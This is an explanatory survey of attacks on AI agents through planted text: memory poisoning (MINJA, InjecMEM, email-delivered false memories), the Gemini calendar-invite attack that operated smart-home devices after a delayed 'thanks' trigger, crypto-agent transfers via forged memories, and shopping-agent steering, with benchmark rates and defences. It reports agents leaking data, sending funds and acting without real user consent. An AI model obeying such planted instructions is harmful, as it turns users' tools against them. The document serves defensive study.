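Here m and each q are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the memory and of a request, and cos is their similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A program keeps rewriting the memory and retains the versions that score higher. The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim's system converts text into numbers. Torres and colleagues gave their attacker a different conversion model from the one the agents used. A defender could also screen each memory before it enters the context.

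Finally, the model has to act on the memory. An approval prompt that shows the recipient's address could stop the redirected email if the user remembers the right address. A false memory has an advantage over an ordinary planted instruction at this stage because the model may read it as something the user said, and the email that would reveal its origin is no longer in the context.

Because an attack has to pass every stage, its overall success rate is a product:

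P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If the assistant reads the text and each of these steps works 80 percent of the time, the whole attack works about half the time. Papers often lead with the rate at which agents save false memories, which can be close to 100 percent even when few of those memories do any harm.

### What the experiments measured

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, the best-known early experiment. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps past exchanges in a memory shared by all its users and consults them as examples. For instance, to make questions about one patient return another patient's records, the attacker asks about the first patient and adds plausible reasoning steps that lead to the second. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the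 added text, until the agent supplies the faulty reasoning itself. The memory now holds an innocent-looking question with a corrupted answer, which the agent may imitate when another user asks about the first patient.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites the original MINJA paper, which reported that agents saved the false records over 95 percent of the time and that the attack succeeded over 70 percent of the time on most datasets. The attacker talks to the agent directly and relies on memory shared between users, so MINJA is not quite indirect injection. It would not work in this form against an assistant that keeps each user's memories separate.

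*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the attack to a single interaction. One part of the planted text makes the memory system retrieve it for a chosen topic, and the other is a command that steers the answer. The assistant answers questions on other topics normally, so the user has less reason to suspect an attack.

Two papers published in July 2026, one by Torres and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, describe attacks that begin with an email from a stranger, which is closer to the threat that users of ordinary assistants face. Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), each with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran each of 16 attack scenarios five times on every pairing of system and model. The agents saved the planted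 text about 98 percent of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60 percent of the time.

The 98 percent is mostly because these systems tend to store everything they read, so the attacker had to do little more than get them to read the planted text. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite material before storing it, ever lost that text. ExpeL was also the hardest system to influence later, with a success rate of 28 to 63 percent depending on the model. It stores accounts of how it carried out past tasks, and Torres and colleagues suggest that a model treats these as examples to consider rather than as established facts. But ExpeL was far more vulnerable than the others to an ordinary prompt injection from the AgentDojo test environment, which succeeded against it 92 percent of the time and almost never against most of the others.

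Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of it in its visible reply, and then acted on it in a new session. They used a real mail server and put one malicious email among harmless ones. The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback, so the researchers trained a model to write such emails, using a local imitation of the victim's agent for training. In 56 test cases not used in training, the attack succeeded 49 times against OpenClaw, a continuously running personal agent, using GPT-5.4, and 40 times against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

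Sonnet 4.6 did much better in the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues. They made 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory to plant, and used the same template for every attack. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8 percent of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 95 percent. On the 200 pairs meant to affect the assistant's future actions, Sonnet 4.6 saved the memory only 15 times. The two studies used different agents and delivery methods, so the comparison is rough, but an email from an attacker that has practised on similar agents may still work against a model that resists a generic template.

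Pulipaka and colleagues estimated that their attack produced the intended behaviour in 41 to 74 percent of conversations overall, and in up to 66 percent of closely related tasks in which the assistant used tools. These figures are safer to rely on than the paper's range of 60 to 89 percent, which is described in the abstract as the share of retrieved memories that led to harmful actions, but in the introduction as the share of memories that the system retrieved.

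*MemPoison* (2026) reports a similar range for ten agents without defences, whose answers shifted towards the attacker's goal in 55 to 67 percent of cases. Memories from tools or other agents did more harm than those from the user. This is a concern for assistants with many apps, which take in much of their material through tools.

### Whether a full memory helps

Some experiments begin with an empty or nearly empty memory, which makes the attacker's task easier. If a system stores only six memories and fetches the five closest to the request, a planted one will usually be among them, however badly it matches. After months of use, the planted memory would have to match the request better than nearly all of the hundreds of real ones. Some of those might also contradict it, for instance by giving a colleague's real address where the planted memory gives a false one.

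*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* criticises the MINJA evaluation for relying on idealised conditions, and reports that the attack was much less effective in its own tests when the memory already contained legitimate records. Torres and colleagues also filled each agent's memory first, by having it process a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar entries, including deadlines that changed. They reset the agent to that state before every attack. Agents running on GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek still retrieved the planted memory about 94 percent of the time. In the systems that rewrite what they store, the rate fell as low as 57 percent with Gemini and 65 percent with Llama.

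The difference in wording probably explains much of this. The attacker in the working-week experiment had tuned each memory to match a likely request. When Torres and colleagues used the AgentDojo injection, which had no such tuning, the agents saved it about as often, but it affected later sessions at most 16.7 percent of the time. They attribute this partly to poor retrieval. A full memory therefore seems to protect well against untuned injections but less well against tuned ones. Five days of office work is also a small memory compared with a real user's, and none of these results shows how a tuned attack would fare against several years of saved chats.

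### Protecting memory

Defences made for ordinary prompt injection work poorly against attacks on stored memory. Torres and colleagues ran their emails through DataFilter, a model trained to detect planted instructions, and it caught none of them. A GPT model asked to look for injections caught 85 percent of the emails that gave orders, but only 6 percent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. A message about a colleague's new address contains nothing suspicious, and a useful assistant should remember it if it is true. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds the same tension in memory design generally, because saving and retrieving more makes agents better at long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

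One proposal is to record where each memory came from and use that when deciding whether to keep it. Torres and colleagues tested this with rules of increasing strictness. In the middle version, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for its usefulness, its reliability, the identity of its source and the kind of information it contains. Ordinary software then calculates

risk = type × (1 − origin)

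and rejects anything that scores 0.6 or more, along with anything that seems too unreliable or useless to keep. The type is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin is 1 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. An instruction from a stranger scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the software rejects it.

But the stranger who claims that a colleague has a new address scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the scoring model rates the address as essential, the claim also passes the usefulness test, even with the lowest reliability score. False facts always score zero for risk, and an instruction from a dishonest colleague scores 0.2. The formula guards against commands, but Torres and colleagues' main example of an attack is a lie about contact details. This may be why the rule had so little effect. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, at least 70 percent of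 the planted memories still got through.

The strictest version did much better because it checks directly whether a memory could cause harm, for example by redirecting messages, and rejects it if so. It also checks for conflicts with other memories and for claims that nobody can verify. A second model then checks the scores for signs that the attacker's text misled the first. With this version, agents saved an average of only 15 percent of planted memories on three of the models, but still saved 77 percent on Llama, the smallest. Torres and colleagues then added a screen that examines each memory again when the agent retrieves it. Together, the two checks brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12 percent on the three stronger models and to 20 percent on Llama. Screening at retrieval therefore helped most on Llama, where the check on saving had let most planted memories through.

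On one memory system, the defence made the agents' answers match the correct ones slightly less closely, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and the researchers chose the numbers in their formulas by intuition. The scoring models also have to read the attacker's text, the same weakness that Wang and colleagues identified in a mediator between apps. An attacker who could practise against the checks, as Zhang and colleagues' attacker practised against an imitation agent, would probably do better.

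Other tests found weaknesses in defences. In *MemPoison*, removing suspicious material from memory reduced the attack success rate to 27 percent overall, with rates ranging from 8 percent on the easiest level to 37 percent on the hardest. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences stopped one model but not another from saving false memories, and that attackers could adapt to these defences. Zhang and colleagues report that their emails still worked against several kinds of defence.

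A simpler measure is to ask the user before saving anything. Constantin (2026) lists this among the known fixes, along with tagging each memory with its source, in *AI agent security*, a round-up of that July's attacks for The Next Web. Asking would at least remove the secrecy that Zhang and colleagues treat as essential to the attack. But an agent that checks email overnight would have to hold its memories until morning, and frequent requests would train people to approve them without reading. The request should also name the source. "Save Maria's new address?" sounds routine, but a note that the address came from an unknown sender would give the user a reason to call Maria.

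Memories could also expire. This would limit the damage from a false memory that nobody notices, but it would do little against an attack that takes effect the next day. It could also delete contact details, which are among the things users most want an assistant to keep. Expiry would work better if it applied only to memories from outside sources and if those memories were renewed only when the user confirmed them. If the assistant renewed a memory whenever it used it, the attacker's most successful entries would remain stored. Torres and colleagues tested neither expiry nor asking the user.

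Recording the source of each memory would be more useful if ordinary software limited what the assistant could do with untrusted ones. Garby and colleagues' language already keeps an untrusted label on anything a program computes from untrusted data. An assistant could store that label with each memory and check it before every sensitive action. It could then learn Maria's new address from an email and suggest it when the user next writes to her, but it would have to ask before sending anything there. A false address would still get into memory, and the protection would depend on the user noticing that it was wrong.

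## Demonstrations of physical and financial harm

The attacks described so far stole or corrupted information. If the user has also connected a smart home or a wallet, the same kind of tool call can operate household devices or send money to a stranger. Researchers have raised the shutters in a real apartment and transferred real cryptocurrency, though most of the financial experiments used test money or simulated shops.

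### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. They hid instructions in calendar invitation titles, email subject lines and shared documents. They ran every test on their own accounts. An attacker would need only the victim's email address and an ordinary laptop.

They sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each.

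| Class | Effect of the planted instruction | Scenarios, with the researchers' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers in the current chat | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Puts a false entry in stored memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the service that delivered the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
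| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different Google service | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another program on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming the user's video over Zoom (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

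Three of the 14 attacks that Nassi and colleagues describe as demonstrated rest on other evidence. For the memory class, they cite Rehberger's earlier attack on Gemini and add no new test. The phishing scenario extends the spam test, in which Gemini recommended a Kickstarter project and linked to it. An attacker could replace that link with one to a fake login page. The worm would extend the email theft, which they did carry out, by having the attacker's server send the same malicious email to the victim's contacts.

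### From an invitation to a window

The home attack starts with a calendar invitation whose title contains the planted instruction. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar may add the event before the user responds to the invitation. Later, the user asks Gemini what events they have this week. Gemini's main model passes the question to a calendar agent, a component that can use only the calendar's tools. The agent returns the list of events, including the attacker's title.

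Google had built in some separation between agents. Each agent kept its working context private, and only the main model could start another agent. But the main model had to read what the calendar agent returned, which included the planted instruction. Wang and colleagues predicted this leak for designs that give each app its own context.

The instruction tells the model to act as a home controller, but to wait until the user types a common word such as "thanks". Gemini lists the week's events and does nothing else. When the user thanks it, the model calls the Google Home agent, which opens the windows. According to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), this delay technique, which Rehberger had first shown on Gemini in February 2024, got around Google's existing safety measures. The delay probably helps because the call to the device comes right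 after a message from the user instead of a calendar lookup.

The researchers used the same method to turn on a boiler and operate the lights. WIRED reports that they believed this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences. They published videos and the wording of their attacks but no success rates, so the study shows that an attacker could make Gemini do these things but not how reliably.

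Google disputed how realistic the set-up was. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the 14 attacks had worked through email subjects or document titles instead. They also note in their paper that a strict calendar setting offers little protection against a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who may already be a known sender for the user's account.

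### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks using a method they adapted from a security standard for cars. They scored each threat's impact from negligible to critical on four scales (money, daily life, safety and privacy) and kept only the highest score. On the money scale, for example, a loss under $100 is minor and one over $10,000 is critical.

They then scored likelihood as the average of six numbers from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. For most of the attacks, their criteria give 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for the knowledge required, 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the user has to do:

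(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A likelihood score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a rating. All the threats except phishing were very likely, so their ratings differ only because of impact.

"Very likely" here means easy to attempt. None of the six numbers measures how often Gemini obeys the instruction, or how many people would want to attack a given user. The impact scores are also judgements. Nassi and colleagues rated opening the windows as severe for safety because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy because someone could photograph the user at home. In WIRED's account of the apartment, however, the shutters over the windows moved, not the windows themselves. Raised shutters expose the people inside but do not let a burglar in, so the privacy score fits the demonstration better than the safety score. A lower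 safety score would not change the overall rating of critical, because only the highest score counts.

The paper reports that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but it lists ten such threats out of 14, which is 71 percent. The difference may come from a table that lists the Zoom attack twice, once by calendar and once by email, because counting it twice gives 11 out of 15, or 73 percent.

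The researchers also estimated how far a combination of defences would reduce the risk, including asking the user before an action that draws on outside data and comparing what the assistant does with and without that data. They judged that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. That lowers the average across the six factors to about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2, and no threat then rates above medium. The estimate is fragile, because one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and the critical-impact threats would be rated high again.

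### Google's fixes and the next attack

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. In its response, which the paper prints in full, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but described substantial changes. It made Gemini require the user's explicit approval for risky operations, including controlling devices and acting across applications. Google also improved its removal of suspicious links and deployed classifiers to detect planted instructions. It tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. Wen told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

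On August 17, 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, the security company SafeBreach reported a way around some of these defences, and it described the attack the following June (SafeBreach, 2026). Or Yair, one of the calendar study's three authors, leads the company's research team. The planted instruction arrives in a notification from a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Slack or Signal, and Gemini's voice assistant can read these notifications aloud. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the attack simulates the user's consent. In one demonstration, Gemini saved a false name for the user, "Danny", in its stored memory, which had not happened in the calendar attacks. In another, it set up a daily task to read the victim's recent messages at 8 p.m. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, an attacker could also have controlled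 home devices and started Zoom calls.

Google confirmed on November 14, 2025, that improved classifiers had mitigated the attack, and TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports no evidence that anyone had used it. The attack is evidence against the estimate that a bypass would take months and a cluster of processors, although Google's defences were not exactly those that Nassi and colleagues had scored. It also suggests that classifiers will need continual updates.

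Evidence of worse physical harm comes only from simulation. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested planted instructions on household robots in a virtual home. One kind of attack was disguised as a notice that objects in the kitchen were contaminated, to make the robot break them. The simulator doesn't model fire or injury, so the researchers inferred the danger from the actions the robots carried out.

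### Cryptocurrency agents with false memories

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. The researchers connected one bot to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and asked it to post and answer replies. When one reply asked for 0.001 ether, as though its writer owned the wallet, the bot sent it. That transfer took place on a test network, where the coins have no value, but the attack also worked on the main network and moved real funds.

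The researchers stopped this attack by marking replies from X as untrusted data, much as Microsoft's Spotlighting does. But the defence failed if the bot's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, because ElizaOS copied its record of that transfer into the context, which made a stranger's request look like another legitimate one.

This suggested a way to attack the bot through its memory. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent the bot a message containing an invented conversation, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered the question and saved the entire message. When a user on X later asked it to transfer some ether, the bot retrieved the invented conversation and sent the ether to the attacker's address. Like the MINJA attack, this one relied on memory shared between users, and ElizaOS also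 shared that memory across platforms. The transfer took place on a test network, so nobody lost money.

To measure how often such attacks work, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks, such as staking coins or placing a trade, with 564 attacks. They ran it on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, placing the same core text in either a tool's result or a retrieved memory. Text in tool results almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories succeeded 55.1 percent of the time against the most advanced model tested. The researchers put the memories straight into the context, so this figure covers only the last stage of a memory attack. The models are also old now.

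Training helped more than warnings did. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on about 2,200 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary ones. On single-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent, and the model became slightly better at its normal work. The test attacks were of the same general type as those in training, so a different type of attack might succeed more often.

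### Shopping agents

Payment companies are building systems that let an agent buy things with the user's card. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard from Google, the user signs a statement of what they want, the merchant signs the cart, and the user's wallet signs the payment. The signatures prove that nobody altered the purchase afterwards, but they don't show whether the agent picked the item because it suited the user or because of something the merchant wrote.

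*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) was an early test of this gap, with 30 trials of a single shopping task, buying basketball shoes. Text planted in product information put the attacker's product first in all ten trials that used it. A separate attack exposed another customer's payment details in two of ten trials.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger set of tests, run in September. The researchers installed Google's sample AP2 system unmodified on their own machines, with 51 fictional customers. The shopper was honest, but the merchant was dishonest and could write anything in a product description.

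In one attack, the description directed the agent to look up another customer's payment methods, which it did in 90 percent of 50 trials. The agent obtained a label, such as the card type and last four digits, so the attack leaked data but did not steal money. Another attack changed the signed cart, for instance by adding an item or altering a price, and succeeded in 56 percent of 50 trials. Both figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample system's default model, after two rounds of rewriting the attacks. The first drafts succeeded 32 and 14 percent of the time, respectively.

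The third attack used a false claim instead of an instruction. The merchant stated, for example, that the cheaper product was discontinued and that a more expensive one was its successor. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the more expensive product in 73.3 percent of 90 trials. Across 17 Google models, the rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 percent, and some of the most capable models were among the easiest to steer. GPT-5.5 followed the claim 41.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. Opus often suggested checking the stock with the merchant or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

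Louck and colleagues also tried this on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the merchant's sentence into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper item in all eight trials. But it recommended the more expensive one in all twelve trials where it fetched the same sentence from a web page. It never did so when the page lacked the sentence. The assistant only made recommendations in these tests and did not buy anything.

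It is debatable whether this third attack is prompt injection. It resembles a shop assistant falsely telling a customer that the cheaper product is discontinued, which many people would believe. A useful shopping agent has to give some weight to what merchants say about their stock. Training a model to ignore commands in outside text will not help here, because the text contains no command. The agent would have to check the claim, as Opus did.

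The loss from this kind of steering is limited to the difference in price, which can be proportionally large. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), seven sales messages planted in search results and product pages led an agent told to shop frugally to buy a $49.99 shirt instead of one that cost $13.71. Studies also differ in which purchases they count as successful attacks. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a planted review recommends a particular product, and the attack succeeds only if the agent buys it. If the review leads the agent to buy some other wrong item, the attack counts as a failure even though the user has still wasted money.

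Browser agents can also shop on ordinary websites, without a payment protocol to check the purchase. In August 2026, Antipov reported on PleaseFix, a group of attacks in which Zenity Labs used emails to hijack such agents. The victim only had to ask the agent to sort through the inbox. The attacks could expose files, take over accounts and, according to the article's headline, shop at someone else's expense.

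### What limits the damage

Blockchain transfers are final, so money that a cryptocurrency agent sends to the wrong person is lost. Customers can usually dispute a card payment, but it is less clear who bears the loss when the customer's own agent placed the order. In *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, Revell (2026) reports that a group of banks has warned that shopping agents risk outpacing consumer protections. In a home, a boiler is easy to switch off once somebody notices it is on, but that may take days if the user is away. Nassi and colleagues recommend that assistants announce what they have done and offer a button to reverse it. Reversing an action does not undo harm it has already led to, such as a burglary through an opened window. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before a device acts.

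Spending limits can block a payment even if the model is completely fooled. AP2's security documentation calls preventing prompt injection infeasible, and AP2 relies on limits such as a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. Yet Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves these limits empty. After running attacks on 27 models, Louck and colleagues applied such limits to the corrupted carts. The list of payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to the attacker. A maximum of $349, the displayed price, rejected all 534 carts in which the price had risen to $401.35. But it let through all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because the attacker had kept the total the same.

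A model that reads an attacker's text is a poor judge of whether the user has agreed to an action. In one test, Patlan and colleagues told models to get the user's approval before any financial transaction. The models often went ahead anyway when the planted false memories were persuasive, and one of those memories stated that the user had already approved. SafeBreach's notification attack on Gemini also worked by faking consent. The surrounding software should therefore ask the user for confirmation and wait for the answer.

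The question also has to contain the right information. A shopper who approves a cart with a genuine product at its genuine price cannot tell that a cheaper one would have met the request. Louck and colleagues propose asking whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest item that fits the request. Their rule flagged all 68 steered carts they tested. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product where the user had not stated a budget, but none of the eight where the user had stated one. They say that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. But if a budget counts as approval, as it did in that test, a merchant can steer the agent to anything below it. With a budget of $60, the switch from the $13.71 shirt to the $49.99 one would go through without a question.

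## Benchmark measurements of how often models obey planted instructions

Estimating how often these attacks work takes many trials under the same conditions. Researchers can't run thousands of attacks on other people's mailboxes, so they simulate the attacks. In a typical benchmark, they write imitation apps, fill them with invented emails, files and payments, and give the model a task from an imaginary user. They plant an instruction in the data the task requires, then check what the model did.

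These benchmarks measure task completion, which is the share of runs in which the model does what the user asked, and attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A low attack success rate means little by itself, because a model that refused every request would score zero. A model can also score high on both measures, for example by sending a colleague a report as the user asked and then sending the attacker the rest of the files in the user's drive.

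### Where the method came from

*InjecAgent* (2024) was the first benchmark of this attack for models that use tools. Each of its 1,054 cases pairs a tool that the user needs with one that the attacker wants the model to misuse. The researchers wrote the first tool's response in advance and planted an instruction in it, so the model only had to read the response and choose its next step. In the data theft cases, the attack counted only if the model fetched private data and then emailed it out. An agent running on GPT-4 obeyed about 24 percent of the time, but this result does not show how often today's models would obey.

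*AgentDojo* (2024) tested models in simulated apps whose contents change as the model acts. The apps simulate an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. The benchmark began with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of a user task and an attacker's task.

In the office workspace, for instance, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. One of those emails contains an instruction to send the user's calendar events to an outside server. The instruction enters through the email app but targets data in the calendar.

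When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated apps to see whether the team leader received the summary and whether the calendar events went out, so no language model has to judge the result. *AgentDojo* also gives the model each attacker's task as a direct request from the user. If the model can't do the task even then, a failed attack may reflect a lack of skill rather than caution.

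### Scores in late 2026

Vendors have dropped some older tests because their models now pass them almost every time. OpenAI retired two, including one called "Connectors", in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In its current internal test, an automated attacker writes the planted instructions. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of them, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also reports an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from contests held in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. With Astra's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

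Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. On a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against it 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. They failed in all 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own browser software. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

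For Gemini, the most useful recent figures come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor. It takes long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on ones the company has found in real products. PromptArmor ran each case five times, with every model at medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Test | Conditions | Attack success rate | Source |
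|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | *FrontierBreach* | 5 runs per case | 2.4% (±2.2) | PromptArmor |
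| Gemini 4 Argon | *FrontierBreach* | 5 runs per case | 4.3% (±2.9) | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | *FrontierBreach* | 5 runs per case | 7.6% (±3.8) | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | *FrontierBreach* | 5 runs per case | 10.0% (±4.2) | PromptArmor |
| Claude Opus 5 | *FrontierBreach* | 5 runs per case | 10.0% (±4.2) | PromptArmor |

These figures don't support a firm ranking. Opus 5 scored better than Astra on Gray Swan's attacks and slightly worse on PromptArmor's, although Anthropic and OpenAI may not have used identical versions of the Gray Swan test. In *FrontierBreach*, the margins of error for Astra and the two Claude models overlap heavily. Gemini 4 Carbon's range doesn't overlap with those of the Claude models, so it seems to have done better than them on that test.

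The gap between these models and the rest is much clearer. Attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases across the 21 models that PromptArmor first tested, and in 91.4 percent against Grok 4.5. Models have also improved quickly. Attacks succeeded in 33.3 percent of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was still presenting as a strong model in July. Cheaper models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large gain for Claude Haiku 5.5.

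A model's score can vary widely between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed 3.77 percent of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's automated test. In another OpenAI test, Sol had a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where planted posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed those instructions 52 percent of the time. Astra read the board less often and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke this behaviour, so 52 percent isn't a typical rate.

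### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. At 0.21 percent, Astra's rate in OpenAI's automated test, the attacker would need about 330 attempts for a 50 percent chance. An attacker can make that many attempts in a morning by emailing every employee of a large company.

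Real attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older Gray Swan figures, in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. The formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99 percent for 100.

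The likely reason is that 4.7 percent is an average over scenarios that vary widely in difficulty. Suppose the attacker has a 7.5 percent chance per attempt in 63 percent of the scenarios and no chance in the others. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7 percent, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds in 34 percent of scenarios, and at least one of 100 in 63 percent, almost exactly the measured results. Real scenarios surely don't divide neatly into two groups, but whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios, putting the average into the formula overstates how often repeated attempts succeed.

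The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, rises with each attempt if the attacker learns from every failure, and falls if the vendor notices the attempts and blocks them.

Outcomes are also not independent across victims, since many of them use the same model. If an email has a 1 percent chance of hijacking each of 1,000 assistants, the attacker can expect ten victims, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the assistants all respond alike, most campaigns will hijack none of them and an occasional one will hijack hundreds.

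*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research suggesting that a large collection of successful attacks may contain many versions of the same attack. Ten thousand rewordings of one trick test only a model's resistance to that trick, but the large number makes the result look more general than it is.

Safeguards make persistent attacks less likely to succeed but don't always stop them. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Against an agent operating a graphical interface, attackers succeeded in 17.8 percent of single attempts. By the 200th attempt, they had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The same model's rate varied by environment, falling to zero in a constrained coding environment.

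### Defences that act on the model or its input

Developers have three main places to intervene before an assistant acts: they can train the model, label the outside text, or filter it.

Developers can train models to make them follow the instruction hierarchy more reliably. They prepare conversations in which a tool returns text containing a command, and reward the model for answering as it should if the command weren't there. Google DeepMind (2025) did this for Gemini 2.5, using an automated attacker to write injections aimed at sensitive information. In one email scenario, SecurityWeek reported, an attack that repeatedly revises its own wording succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5.

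OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more intensive version. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models through self-play, in which the attacker and its targets improve against each other. GPT-Red earns rewards for injections that work, and OpenAI uses the attacks it finds to train new models, including Astra, to resist them while still finishing the user's task. Astra's 99.79 percent is therefore harder to interpret, because the test attacks came from the same programme as the training attacks. The Gray Swan result is better evidence of how the training carries over to attacks that other people wrote.

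In the research Zorz describes, training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. If most of the examples repeat the same few tricks, a model may learn to recognise those tricks instead of checking where an instruction came from. That would fit the role confusion Ye and colleagues measured.

Labelling outside text does not require retraining the model. Microsoft's Spotlighting, for example, can insert a special character between the words of an email, so that every part of the text is marked as coming from outside. Another technique repeats the user's request after the outside text, because models tend to give weight to the text that comes last. Google adds security reminders to Gemini's context for a similar purpose. All these methods still depend on the model to act on the label or reminder.

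A detection filter is a separate model that reads outside text and blocks anything resembling an attack. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate messages than attacks. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a filter catches 99 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary emails. It will block about 100 legitimate emails for each attack it catches. A vendor can reduce these errors by making the filter less sensitive, but that lets through attacks like EchoLeak, whose email looked like staff guidance.

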